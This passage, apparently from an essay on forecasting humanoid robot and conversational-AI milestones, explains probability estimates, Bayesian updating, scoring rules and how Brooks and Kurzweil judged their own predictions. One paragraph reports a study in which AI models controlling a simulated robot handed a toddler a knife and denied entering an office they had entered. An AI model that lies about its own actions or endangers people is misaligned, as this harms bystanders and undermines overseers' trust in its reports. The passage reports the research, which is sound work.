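The last row accounts for the chance that nobody runs the test. A puts that chance at 10% for Q1 and 20% for Q2, which needs a company willing to let an outsider choose the chores. Without this adjustment, A would give Q1 89% and Q2 50%.

### The chance in each year

A can check the 40% for Q2 by asking what it implies for each of the three years left. If the yearly chance is constant, it has to be about 15.7%:

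1 − (1 − 0.157)³ ≈ 0.40

The part in brackets is the chance that a year goes by without a pass. Cubing it gives the chance of no pass in all three years, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one pass. Dividing 40% by three gives 13.3% a year, which is too low because it produces only about 35% over the three years.

A constant yearly probability suits events such as floods, which are about as likely next year as the year after. It suits Q2 less well, because robots have to improve until they reach a fixed threshold. With ten chores in each of 30 homes, a robot must finish 270 out of 300. A robot that finishes 56% of chores on average would almost never reach 270 by luck. One that averages 85% would reach it about one time in a hundred, and one that averages 90% would reach it slightly more than half the time. Most of the probability therefore falls late in the forecast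 period, when a robot's true success rate is close to 90%.

A might therefore give 8% for 2027, 15% for 2028 if no robot has passed by then, and 23% for 2029 on the same condition. The total is again 40%, since 1 − 0.92 × 0.85 × 0.77 ≈ 0.40. If 2027 ends without a pass, A's forecast for the remaining two years should drop to 29% with a constant yearly chance, but only to 35% with a rising one. Either way, A has to lower the forecast even if there has been no bad news.

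### Putting the two together in Q3

For Q3, A multiplies the chance of Q1, the chance of Q2, and the chance that somebody joins the two abilities and passes the test, given that Q1 and Q2 have both come true:

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.192, or about 0.2

The 0.6 is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing assuming that others have happened. A gets it purely by judgment, multiplying a 75% chance that a team builds a good enough combined robot by an 80% chance that somebody runs the comparison with a hidden operator. If A were certain that people would run all three tests, the figure for Q3 would be about 33%.

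Two recent papers suggest that the probability shouldn't be much higher than 0.75. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested how well general-purpose AI models control robots. The best model, Astra, succeeded in 76 of 182 manipulation tasks. On a task that involved sitting down, Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the target, got within 20 cm of it and issued a command to sit in seven of eight trials, but it never completed the task.

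*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text the models nearly always behaved well. When controlling the robot, one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and another denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected it had gone in. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But a robot that gives a false account of what it has just done would not fool Q3's observers for long.

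Timing is also a problem. On A's rising schedule, 18 of the 40 percentage points for Q2 fall in 2029. If a team needed a full year after a Q2 pass to prepare for Q3, the 0.6 would have to drop to 0.55 or lower, even if nothing else went wrong. To keep 0.6, A has to assume that some team will work on both at once, or that a single study will settle both. That is possible, but 0.6 looks a little high.

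#### Why Q3 cannot be the most probable

Q3 can't be more probable than Q2, because it includes the Q2 standard and so can only come true if Q2 does. This is easy to forget because a robot that chats while it cooks is easier to picture than a success rate across 30 homes, and a vivid story tends to feel likely.

In A's sum, Q3 can't be more probable than Q1 either, because A counts Q3 only in futures where Q1 also comes true. This is a simplification, since a robot could pass Q3 without passing Q1. If A gives Q3 a 10% chance in futures where Q2 comes true and Q1 doesn't, the probability of Q3 rises by 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.8 percentage points.

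#### If progress in one goes with progress in the other

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.4 assumes that Q1 and Q2 are independent, so that learning of a pass in one would not change A's probability for the other. They are probably not quite independent. The same general-purpose models increasingly do both jobs, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite recent work in which Astra beat specialised robot models at handling objects. A boom or collapse in AI investment would also affect both.

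Suppose A gives Q2 a 45% chance if Q1 comes true and 20% if it doesn't. The overall chance of Q2 is still 40%, but the chance of both rises from 32% to 36%, and Q3 rises from 19% to about 22%. If Q2 never came true without Q1, Q3 would reach 24%. If Q1 and Q2 overlapped as little as possible, Q3 would fall to 12%. The assumption therefore has a modest effect, mainly because A thinks Q1 is likely.

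### Updating on a new result

Suppose Figure repeats its 30-home test in 2027 with the same chores and rules, and success rises from 56% to 75%. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of Q2, but A first has to judge how likely such a result would be if Q2 is going to come true (say 70%) and if it isn't (say 35%).

Out of 100 possible futures, A expects Q2 to come true in 40, and 28 of those (70%) include the 75% result. It doesn't come true in the other 60, and 21 of those (35%) include the result. Once the result is in, only these 49 futures remain possible, and Q2 comes true in 28 of them:

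(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.35) = 0.28 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.57

A should therefore raise Q2 from 40% to 57%. If the other inputs stay the same, Q3 rises to about 27%. The update is limited because 75% is still well short of 90% and Figure would still have chosen the chores. A would learn more from 75% on chores that somebody else had drawn at random.

If Figure repeats the test and falls short of 75%, A should use the same figures to lower the Q2 forecast to about 24%. Weighted by how likely A thinks each result is, the two possible new forecasts average 40%, the same as A's starting forecast. A forecaster who expects the next result to raise the forecast on average should raise it now.

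Small changes in the success rate, such as a rise from 56% to 60%, deserve little weight. With 420 trials, chance alone could move the rate by about five points either way, and probably a bit more because many trials took place in the same homes.

Most news is of this minor kind. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examined over 400,000 forecasts and found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions. Less skilled forecasters tended to make rare, large revisions or repeat their first answer. A should probably revise by a point or two as evidence comes in, and save a jump of 17 points for something as informative as a repeat of the 30-home test.

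### Forecaster B

Forecaster B is more sceptical and gives Q1 a 50% chance, Q2 10% and Q3 2%, which are also illustrative figures. B calculates Q3 as 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4, where 0.4 is the chance that someone will join the parts, lower than A's estimate. B and A agree on how likely people are to run the tests for Q1 and Q2. If those tests were certain to be run, B would give Q1 about 56% and Q2 12.5%, while A would give them 89% and 50%.

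The forecasters disagree most about whether more training data will make robots reliable. Researchers are also divided, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Jonathan Hurst calls the idea fundamentally flawed, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the methods that worked for language don't work for robots. However, Physical Intelligence reports that its newer model, π0.7, can combine skills it learned separately. For example, it almost managed to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, although nobody had taught it that job. A gives more weight to how much the robot did without training on the task, and B to its failure to finish.

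B also trusts different measurements. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* cites a Stanford report in which the best method scored 89.4% on a set of short, tidy tasks in simulation. On a benchmark built around 1,000 realistic household activities, the best team completed 12.4%. B thinks the second benchmark is closer to chores drawn at random. A replies that the 12.4% result dates from early 2026, before Helix 2.5.

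B judges the pace of change by Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), which found that in each year of a 50-year period, robots became able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. At that pace, they would become able to do only about 6% of the remaining work in three years. This argument seems weak, because a 50-year average can hide a recent acceleration. Anthropic also found that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks, but mostly in limited settings. Q2 is largely about making them work in unfamiliar settings, which the 2% figure doesn't measure.

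Finally, B gives more weight to past predictions that failed. Bhamidipaty and colleagues recall a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. B also notes that few "will it happen?" questions resolve YES. In a test set described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the share was 11% for Polymarket, 15% for Metaculus and 18% for Manifold. Those questions cover many subjects, so they should count for less than cases about robots, but they are a reason not to start at 50% by default.

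The disagreement on Q1 is narrower. B doubts that voice systems will lose their flat intonation and servile manner in time, and doesn't think success in typed chats is much evidence of how they will do in speech.

A's figure for Q3 is almost ten times B's. To find the source of the gap, we can give B one of A's inputs at a time. B's 2% becomes 3.2% with A's figure for Q1, 3% with A's figure for joining, and 8% with A's figure for Q2. Most of their disagreement about talking robots therefore comes from their different forecasts for housework, so looking for new evidence on chores would help them more than arguing about conversation.

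The same evidence may move B more than A. Suppose B expects robots to stall well below 75% if Q2 fails, and so thinks a 75% result is 3.5 times as likely if Q2 comes true as if it fails. B should then go from 10% to 28%, while A should only double the odds.

### A spread over dates

A single probability for 2029 leaves out what the forecaster expects before and afterwards. A fuller forecast gives the chance that a robot will have met the Q2 standard by each of several dates:

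| By the end of | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 3% |
| 2028 | 22% | 7% |
| 2029 | 40% | 10% |
| 2030 | 54% | 13% |
| 2035 | 75% | 27% |
| 2050 | 88% | 57% |

The figures can never fall from one row to the next, and they don't have to reach 100%. A gives a 12% chance that the first pass comes after 2050 or never. B assumes a constant chance of about 3.5% a year. A's yearly chance rises until 2030 and then drops, because four years without a pass would suggest that some obstacle is harder than A believed.

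Both forecasters can also use the table to check their figures against the year when they think the chance reaches 50%. In A's column that year is 2030, and in B's it is around 2046. If B's instinctive answer is 2035, either that date or the 10% for 2029 needs reconsidering.

A shorter way to state a spread is to give the dates by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance, plus any probability left for the distant future. Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created that the general public judges* (2023) uses this form. In December 2024 the crowd's dates were 2037, 2050 and 2073, which imply a yearly chance of about 2.4% until the start of 2037 and about 3.1% from then until 2050. So this crowd also expected the yearly chance to rise at first.

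### Common errors

Forecasters can easily extend a trend past the range where it makes sense. The winning time in Beijing's robot half-marathon fell by more than two-thirds in a year. Another drop of the same proportion would bring it to about 16 minutes, or a speed of 80 km/h. Success rates also have a ceiling, so a forecaster should look at how fast the failures are shrinking. Figure's test compared two versions of the model in the same trials, so the rise from 9% to 56% isn't a trend over time and can't be extrapolated to 2027.

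People also mistake a film clip for evidence of a success rate. Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. Even a long film can leave out the failures. Adcock posted four hours of footage from the 30 homes, far more than most companies release. But if a successful trial took ten minutes, the 237 successes would fill almost 40 hours, so a company with a 56% success rate could publish four hours without showing a failure. The footage is good evidence of what the robot can do and how fast it moves, but measuring how often it succeeds requires a count of all the trials.

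Finally, forecasters tend to round small chances down to zero. When researchers rounded the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5%, the forecasts became less accurate. That rounding would turn B's 2% for Q3 into 0%. A can safely round 19.2% to "about 20%", because the inputs are much rougher than that. Under Bayes' rule, zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so a forecaster who starts at zero would have to stay there even after watching a robot pass 29 of the 30 homes.

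## Scoring the forecast and judging a forecaster's record

Suppose that by the end of 2029 a voice system has passed Q1, but no robot has passed Q2 or Q3. Forecaster A gave the three questions 80%, 40% and 20%, and Forecaster B gave them 50%, 10% and 2% (these numbers are still illustrative). A was closer on the voice question, and B was closer on both robot questions. Two standard ways of adding up the errors give opposite answers about who did better overall.

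### Two scoring rules

The Brier score subtracts the outcome, *o*, from the stated probability, *q*, and squares the result. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (*q* − *o*)²

The Brier score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for complete confidence in the wrong answer, so lower is better. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. His version also counted the probability of the event not happening, which doubles every score, so numbers from different forecasting sites are directly comparable only if the sites use the same version.

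The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln *q* if the event happened, or ln(1 − *q*) if it didn't

Higher scores are better here. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less, with no lower limit. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

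Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. Suppose B believes that Q2 has a 10% chance and is wondering what to write down. Under the Brier rule, B expects a penalty of

0.1(1 − *q*)² + 0.9*q*² = 0.09 + (*q* − 0.1)²

B can't avoid the 0.09, which comes from not knowing the outcome. The other term is zero only if B writes 10%. Under the log rule, B's expected score is 0.1 ln *q* + 0.9 ln(1 − *q*), and its slope is 0.1/*q* − 0.9/(1 − *q*). The slope is positive below 10% and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when B writes 10%.

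Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, A would expect to lose 0.48 on Q2 by honestly saying 40%, but only 0.40 by saying 0%. Forecasters who wanted to win would soon report only 0% or 100%, even when they had doubts.

### Why the two rules disagree

| Question | Outcome | A's Brier | B's Brier | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
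| Q1 | Yes | 0.040 | 0.250 | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| Q2 | No | 0.160 | 0.010 | −0.51 | −0.11 |
| Q3 | No | 0.040 | 0.0004 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Overall | | mean 0.080 | mean 0.087 | sum −0.96 | sum −0.82 |

A wins on the Brier score and B wins on the log score. Under the Brier rule, A gains 0.21 on B in Q1, then loses 0.15 in Q2 and 0.04 in Q3, which leaves A just ahead. Under the log rule, A gains 0.47 in Q1 but loses 0.41 in Q2 and 0.20 in Q3.

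The difference comes from Q3. Squaring shrinks small errors, so the Brier rule hardly distinguishes 20% from 2% when the event doesn't happen. The log rule depends on the ratio between the probabilities given to the actual outcome, so B's 98% has a useful advantage over A's 80%. If a robot had passed Q3, B would have had a much worse log score than A, −3.91 against −1.61. The log score is probably better for people who stand to lose a lot when a "2%" event happens, while the Brier score suits those who don't want one badly wrong forecast to dominate a long record.

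However, B wins on the log score partly because of how we chose the questions. Once every robot had failed Q2, the answer to Q3 had to be no. B was right to doubt that robots could do housework, but scoring both questions credits B twice for that doubt. If we score only Q1 and Q2, A wins under both rules, with a mean Brier score of 0.100 against 0.130 and a log score of −0.73 against −0.80.

A fairer method is to score Q3 only if Q2 comes true, using the chance each forecaster gave Q3 on that condition (50% for A and 20% for B). No forecaster then gets credit twice for the same outcome. A still leads only narrowly. Treating Q1 and Q2 as independent, A gave a 48% chance to "Q1 passes and Q2 fails", and B gave it 45%. If A had thought that success in talking made success in housework slightly more likely, and so had given Q2 a 45% chance if Q1 came true, A's figure would drop to 44% and B would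 win again.

### Three questions are too few

If B's probabilities are exactly right, and Q1 and Q2 are independent, A still has a 55% chance of winning on the Brier score, because B wins only if machines fail at both talking and housework. If A's probabilities are exactly right, B still has a 60% chance of winning on the log score, because B wins whenever Q2 fails. So a forecaster who knows the true odds can still be more likely to lose a short contest than to win it. A proper scoring rule gives the better-informed forecaster the better *average* score over many questions.

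The number of questions needed to tell two forecasters apart depends on how much their forecasts differ. If one says 40% and the other says 10%, as A and B do on Q2, and one of them is right, the difference should be fairly clear after 16 to 43 independent questions. If one says 40%, the other says 30%, and the truth is 30%, it takes about 340. (At these numbers of questions, the expected gap in the Brier score is twice its standard error.) Nobody has 340 independent questions about talking robots, so a forecaster's record will have to include other subjects, and a good record on elections may not carry over to questions about robots.

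### Scoring a forecast of a date

A yes-or-no score treats a robot that passes in January 2030 in the same way as one that never passes. If the forecasters have given a spread over dates, we can do better with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*

*F*(*t*) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time *t*. *H*(*t*) is 0 until the event happens and 1 from then on. The formula computes the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?" at every moment and adds up the scores. Since each score rewards honesty, the total does too.

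If we check only once a year, we can do this by hand. Suppose a robot first meets the Q2 standard during 2030:

| End of | A said | B said | Happened yet? | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 3% | No | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 2028 | 22% | 7% | No | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| 2029 | 40% | 10% | No | 0.160 | 0.010 |
| 2030 | 54% | 13% | Yes | 0.212 | 0.757 |
| Total | | | | 0.43 | 0.77 |

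B scores much better than A on the original question, with its 2029 deadline, but A scores better on the dates because A expected robots to arrive at about that time and B didn't. If no robot had passed in 2030 either, the totals would be 0.51 for A and 0.03 for B.

The CRPS is in the same units as the forecast time, here years. If a pundit names a single date with complete certainty, the CRPS is the number of years by which that date was wrong, so we can compare the pundit with a forecaster who gave a spread of dates.

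The scorer has to fix an end date in advance. A left a 12% chance that the first pass would come after 2050 or never. If a robot passes in 2030 and we go on counting for ever, that 12% adds a small penalty every year, and the total grows without limit. Until a robot passes, the running total is misleading because it always favours whoever expected the longest wait.

### Calibration and a simple baseline

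Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for their other probabilities. To check this, we group past forecasts by stated probability and count how many came true in each group.

The groups have to be large. With ten forecasts at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will get between five and nine right about 92% of the time, so almost any result looks acceptable. With a hundred, the same forecaster will nearly always get between 61 and 79 right. A and B each gave three different probabilities and used each only once, so we can't say anything about their calibration.

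Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Suppose 30 out of 100 predictions about robots come true. Someone who gives every prediction a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Someone else gives 50 of the predictions a 10% chance, and 5 of those come true. They give the other 50 a 50% chance, and 25 of those come true. This second person is just as well calibrated but has a better (lower) score of 0.17, because their forecasts separate the more likely predictions from the less likely ones.

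A score also means little until we compare it with what a simple rule would have achieved. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and both A and B beat that comfortably. A tougher baseline is the midpoint of each range of base rates from past predictions, which is 52.5% for Q1, 16.5% for Q2 and 6.5% for Q3. Its mean Brier score is 0.086, which is about 1% better than B's, and A's is only about 7% better than the baseline's. The baseline's log score of −0.89 also falls between A's and B's. So neither A nor B clearly beats this baseline, despite their work on voice systems and robot hands.

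That comparison is fair only if the scorer chooses the baseline before the outcome is known. Otherwise a scorer who likes A can pick a weak baseline.

### Forecasts that change

A good forecaster revises a forecast as time passes. If no robot passes, A's forecast for Q2 should fall from 40% at the end of 2026 to 35% a year later and 23% a year after that. A would score 0.16 on the first forecast alone and 0.05 on the last alone. Averaging the scores from all three dates gives 0.11, which gives A some credit for learning but still counts the first forecast.

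However, averaging favors latecomers. Someone who joins in December 2029 and says 1% will probably get a nearly perfect score, even though by then everybody can see that no robot is close. Comparisons between two forecasters should therefore use only the dates when both had an active forecast. Each forecast should also stay active until its author replaces it, so that nobody can avoid a bad score by going silent when their forecast starts to look wrong.

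### Partial success and tests that nobody runs

Suppose a robot finishes 264 of its 300 chores in Q2, or 88%. The answer is NO, and A gets the same penalty as if the robot had failed every chore. A referee who scores the near miss as 0.5 makes things worse, because anyone who said 50% then gets a perfect score, and forecasters will start to predict the referee's generosity as well as the robot's ability.

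It's better to ask forecasters for more than one number. They could give separate probabilities that the success rate will reach 50%, 70% and 90%, or a probability distribution over the success rate, which we can score with the CRPS in percentage points instead of years. Epoch AI, a research group, assesses robots on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and how well they transfer to new places. A robot might do well on some of these and badly on others, which a single verdict would hide.

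Under the rules of the specimen questions, the answer is NO if nobody runs the test. A's penalty on Q2 would then be 0.16 and B's only 0.01, so B would look like the better judge of robots although no robot had attempted the test. To avoid this, we can split the question into whether somebody will run the test and whether a robot will pass if they do. A and B both gave an 80% chance that somebody would run the Q2 test. If it takes place, A gives a robot a 50% chance of passing and B gives it 12.5%. If nobody runs it, we leave the second part unscored, and A and B get the same penalty of 0.64 for the first.

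A company will probably cancel a test it expects to fail, so leaving out cancelled tests removes many of the failures and makes the remaining machines look better than average. Forecasters should allow for this when they give the second number, and the scorer should publish how many tests were cancelled.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The predictions that Rodney Brooks published on 1 January 2018 raise all of these difficulties. They cover self-driving cars, robots and AI, and space travel, and he promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. Few forecasters have opened their predictions to so much checking. Brooks also has an interest in the outcome, since he has founded several robot companies.

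In the original post, Brooks used three kinds of date. "NET 2030", short for "no earlier than", means the event will not happen before 2030. "BY 2040" means it will have happened by then. "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some entries have both a NET and a BY date, which makes a window, but no entry has a probability.

Three entries bear directly on machines that talk and move like people:

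| Brooks's wording | Dates given in 2018 | His view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A conversational agent that "carries long term context" and seldom slips into "recognizable and repeated patterns" | Lab demo NET 2023; deployed systems 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |
| "Dexterous robot hands generally available" | NET 2030; BY 2040 ("I hope!") | Still open; very slow progress on hands with fingers |
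| "A robot that can navigate around just about any US home", including steps, clutter and narrow gaps | Lab demo NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration yet |

The conversation entry was a partial success. Brooks judged that half of it had come true in 2023, when people could talk aloud to ChatGPT and it didn't fall into obvious patterns. The other half required long-term context, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) he wrote that language models would still need some kind of memory for past episodes. By then ChatGPT could keep notes about a user from one chat to the next, so a more lenient judge might have counted that half as true too. The wording doesn't settle it, because "long term" could mean an hour or a decade.

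The date is also unclear, because "2025" has neither NET nor BY in front of it. If it means "no earlier than 2025", the prediction isn't wrong if the event happens later. If it means "by 2025", the prediction failed on Brooks's own reading. He chose the second interpretation, which counted against him.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) marks his predictions green if they were accurate, red if they were too pessimistic and blue if they were too optimistic. He also refused to accept the Covid pandemic as an excuse for anybody's late technology. He argued that optimistic predictions fail because something unexpected always gets in the way, and that if a pandemic counts as an excuse, so does a problem that turned out harder than the engineers thought. His reasoning seems right for any question with a deadline.

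### Success with hidden help

In January 2025, Brooks (2025) added the label "hemming and hawing" for cases where the public thinks a promised technology has arrived much sooner than he predicted, but people are helping the machine in ways the company doesn't disclose. Brooks wants credit for his predictions in these cases.

His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he describes three groups of people who support them. Customer agents answer passengers who report a problem. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers go out for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

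A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much this help can matter. Waymo's cars could treat a traffic light that was out as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but so many requests came in at once that staff fell behind, and waiting cars added to the jams. On an ordinary day, a passenger would have had no reason to notice that staff were helping.

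"Undisclosed" may be too strong a word for Waymo's remote staff, since Brooks says that the companies acknowledge such staff without advertising them. In his 2018 post, Brooks said that his milestones were about viable businesses, but his entry for a first driverless taxi service didn't mention remote operators. He ruled them out in January 2019, before Waymo opened its service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. He therefore didn't add the condition to escape a result, though it did make his prediction safer. An outside judge might have reached the same verdict without that condition, because the service was in a suburb and Brooks had specified a major city.

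More recently he has changed a criterion to his own disadvantage. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now counts services with remote helpers. This is much better than changing a criterion in his own favor, but it would be better still to keep the original wording and report the results under both versions.

Home robots raise the same issue. In July 2026 ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported that selected customers could have their homes cleaned for $30 an hour. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) describes the same kind of service from the start-up Tau Robotics, where a person at a central location operates every robot with some help from AI. Neither headline mentions a human operator. Tau isn't hiding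 the operators, but its robots don't count towards Q2, however well they clean.

Brooks's 2021 scorecard has a list of questions that reporters should put to driverless-car companies. Most of them work for household robots with small changes:

- Is an employee in the home, and can that person stop the robot or take over?
- Can anyone send the robot instructions from a distance, even just a hint about where to go?
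- How many robots does each remote helper look after *today*, as opposed to in the company's plans?
- In which homes, at what times and under what conditions does the robot refuse to work?

The question about hints matters most because a company can truthfully say that nobody steers its robot even if somebody tells it which cupboard to open. For Q2, the organiser should therefore record every message that reaches the robot during a test, and count a chore as failed if any message came from a person trying to help.

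### Two predictions settled early

On 26 July 2026 Brooks marked seven predictions as settled before their dates had passed. Two were about robots, and both were dated "no earlier than 2028". One was for a robot that physically helps elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing. The other was for a robot that carries a parcel the last ten yards of a delivery, from the vehicle into the house.

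He reasoned that eight of the ten years had passed with "no real visible progress", so robots would not be doing either job before 2028. For elderly care, he knew of no solid demonstration of even one of the tasks. He pointed out that existing food delivery robots need someone to load them, a customer to unload them and a remote operator for emergencies.

He is very probably right about both. But he has made a new forecast, about 17 months before the deadline, and a scorer should treat it as one. If he is 98% sure that something won't happen, he can record a 2% probability and wait for the deadline. Settling early also tends to inflate a running total, because someone who predicts that things won't happen can claim successes long before anybody can prove a failure. He settled six of his seven early calls in his own favour. To his credit, he settled the seventh, which said that tourists would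 be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, against himself.

### Has any laboratory shown it?

In the same post, Brooks wrote about his home-navigation entry that "there has been no lab demonstration of this capability". He said the homes in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around, and real homes are hard for robots. He has some authority here, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes.

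One much-reported trial from that summer fits his complaint well. In June, *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) described a robot that made breakfast in under eight minutes. A first batch of 100 such robots had entered household testing, but this one rolled on wheels and was working in a model apartment of about 150 square metres. However, Physical Intelligence had already put wheeled robots to work in unfamiliar real homes in 2025, so his remark about film sets was too sweeping even when he made it.

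Less than eight weeks later, Figure published its trial of Helix 2.5 on a legged robot in 30 real, rented homes. 腾讯科技 describes the robot squeezing through narrow spaces to make a bed, which is close to what Brooks meant by narrow pathways. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means the judges didn't know which version of the model was controlling the robot. That would make it harder for Figure's staff to favour the newer version, even unintentionally.

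Also in September, a team from Caltech and Stanford released *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a system that lets a general-purpose AI model direct a humanoid's walking, grasping and drawer-opening. The robot tidies a kitchen it has never seen. It also fetches medicine that is out of view when it gets the request, by searching its stored images of the room. This is useful evidence about navigation because the robot has to remember where things are, but it comes from only one kitchen.

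Neither result meets the whole entry. Putting toys in a basket, folding towels and making a bed don't require a robot to climb a step, which Brooks has insisted on from the beginning. In January 2026 he said that no home robot could get around a cluttered home and "deal with even a single step". Thirty rentals in one part of California also fall well short of "just about any US home". Read strictly, his July statement seems to have held up until December. However, a robot that finishes more than half its chores in strangers' homes has demonstrated much of what he said nobody had shown, and he should probably say so in his next scorecard.

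He predicted that a laboratory demonstration would come no earlier than 2026. There was none before Figure's trial in 2026, so he was right whether that trial counts or the first demonstration is still to come.

### What a "no earlier than" date can earn

A NET forecast can be wrong only if the event happens before the given date. "NET 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never. Anyone who wrote "NET 2100" for every technology would have an excellent record for decades. Of Brooks's 2018 entries about robots, only the one on dexterous hands also has a BY date, so it is the only one that slow progress could prove wrong.

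He evidently feels this himself. In July he said that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home-navigation products were in "real danger". By his own definition they can't be, because a NET date fails only if something arrives too soon. He seems to treat a NET date partly as the year when he expects the thing to happen. He had dated a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars NET 2021, and when 2021 came without one, he called himself "technically correct" but admitted that he had expected such lanes. His colour scheme sensibly includes a light blue for NET dates that were accurate but whose events still hadn't happened years later.

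A forecaster can still earn credit for NET dates that disagree with people who said "soon". Brooks keeps a slide of 21 predictions about driverless cars that he collected in 2017, many of them from senior executives. By January 2021 the dates of twelve had passed, and by his count none had come true. Someone who had given each of those twelve a 60% chance would have received a Brier penalty of 0.36 on each, compared with 0.01 for someone who had given 10%. Brooks was clearly closer to right than the executives, and his view was unpopular in 2018.

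But we can't say how much better, because he never stated the 10% himself. If "NET" means a 5% chance that the event comes earlier, his penalty is 0.0025 for each success and 0.90 for each failure. If it means 20%, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.64. A friendly scorer could choose 5% for the predictions that came true and 20% for the ones that didn't. It is too late to settle this for the old predictions, but 19 were still open in July, and he could give a probability for each.

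A forecast that gives a window of dates is more informative, because it can fail by being too early or too late. Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody would already have published papers on it. Language models fit both parts, and the key paper had appeared in 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models.

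Brooks's newer predictions are harder to score. He predicts, for example, that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he adds that it could improve markedly and still fit that description. Because he doesn't list tasks to test, the score in 2036 will depend on his own impression of the robots then in use.

### Ray Kurzweil marks his own work

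Brooks judges his own forecasts fairly strictly. Ray Kurzweil, who made the Turing test bet with Kapor, shows how generous self-assessment can be. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he made many predictions for 2009. Reviews he later commissioned found 102 of 108 correct (94%) in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another. He added that even the wrong ones were not all wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues report an outside assessment that Stuart Armstrong organised. He split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order and worked down the list, so nobody could pick the easy or memorable ones. Every volunteer judged at least ten, and one judged all 172. They counted a statement as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after the predicted date. Armstrong also told them to consider whether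 a statement would have helped someone in 1999 plan for the future, not just whether it looked impressive afterwards.

| Verdict | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Couldn't classify | 58 | 11% |

The volunteers found 42% true or weakly true, less than half Kurzweil's own figure. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website, was harsher and called 57% false or weakly false, but their assessment was neither blinded nor randomised.

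Part of the gap could come from how people divided the same book into predictions, since their counts were 108, 147 and 172. A long sentence with one mistake might count as one success, or as three successes and a failure. Generous scoring of vague cases could also contribute. But these factors can't easily explain the whole gap. Even if we count every weakly false and unclassifiable assessment as true, the total is only 68%.

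Armstrong and colleagues think 42% is impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. They conclude that Kurzweil's method of extending trends in computing deserves more attention than his personal judgment, because someone who marks himself at 86% or more on such a record is not learning much from his mistakes. This conclusion seems stronger than their claim that 42% is impressive. Kurzweil gave no probabilities, and nobody had written down what an ordinary well-informed person would have predicted in 1999, so we have no baseline for the 42%. It could reflect real foresight, or many of the predictions could have been fairly safe.

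Brooks's scorecards have never had an equivalent test. His comments are detailed enough that readers can argue with each verdict, which is a strength, but he writes the predictions, interprets them and scores them himself. Nine strangers with a randomised list might well agree with most of his verdicts, but they would probably disagree about the taxis.

### A scoring procedure

The following steps would work for Q1 to Q3. The forecasters and the scorer should agree on all of them before anyone knows the outcome.

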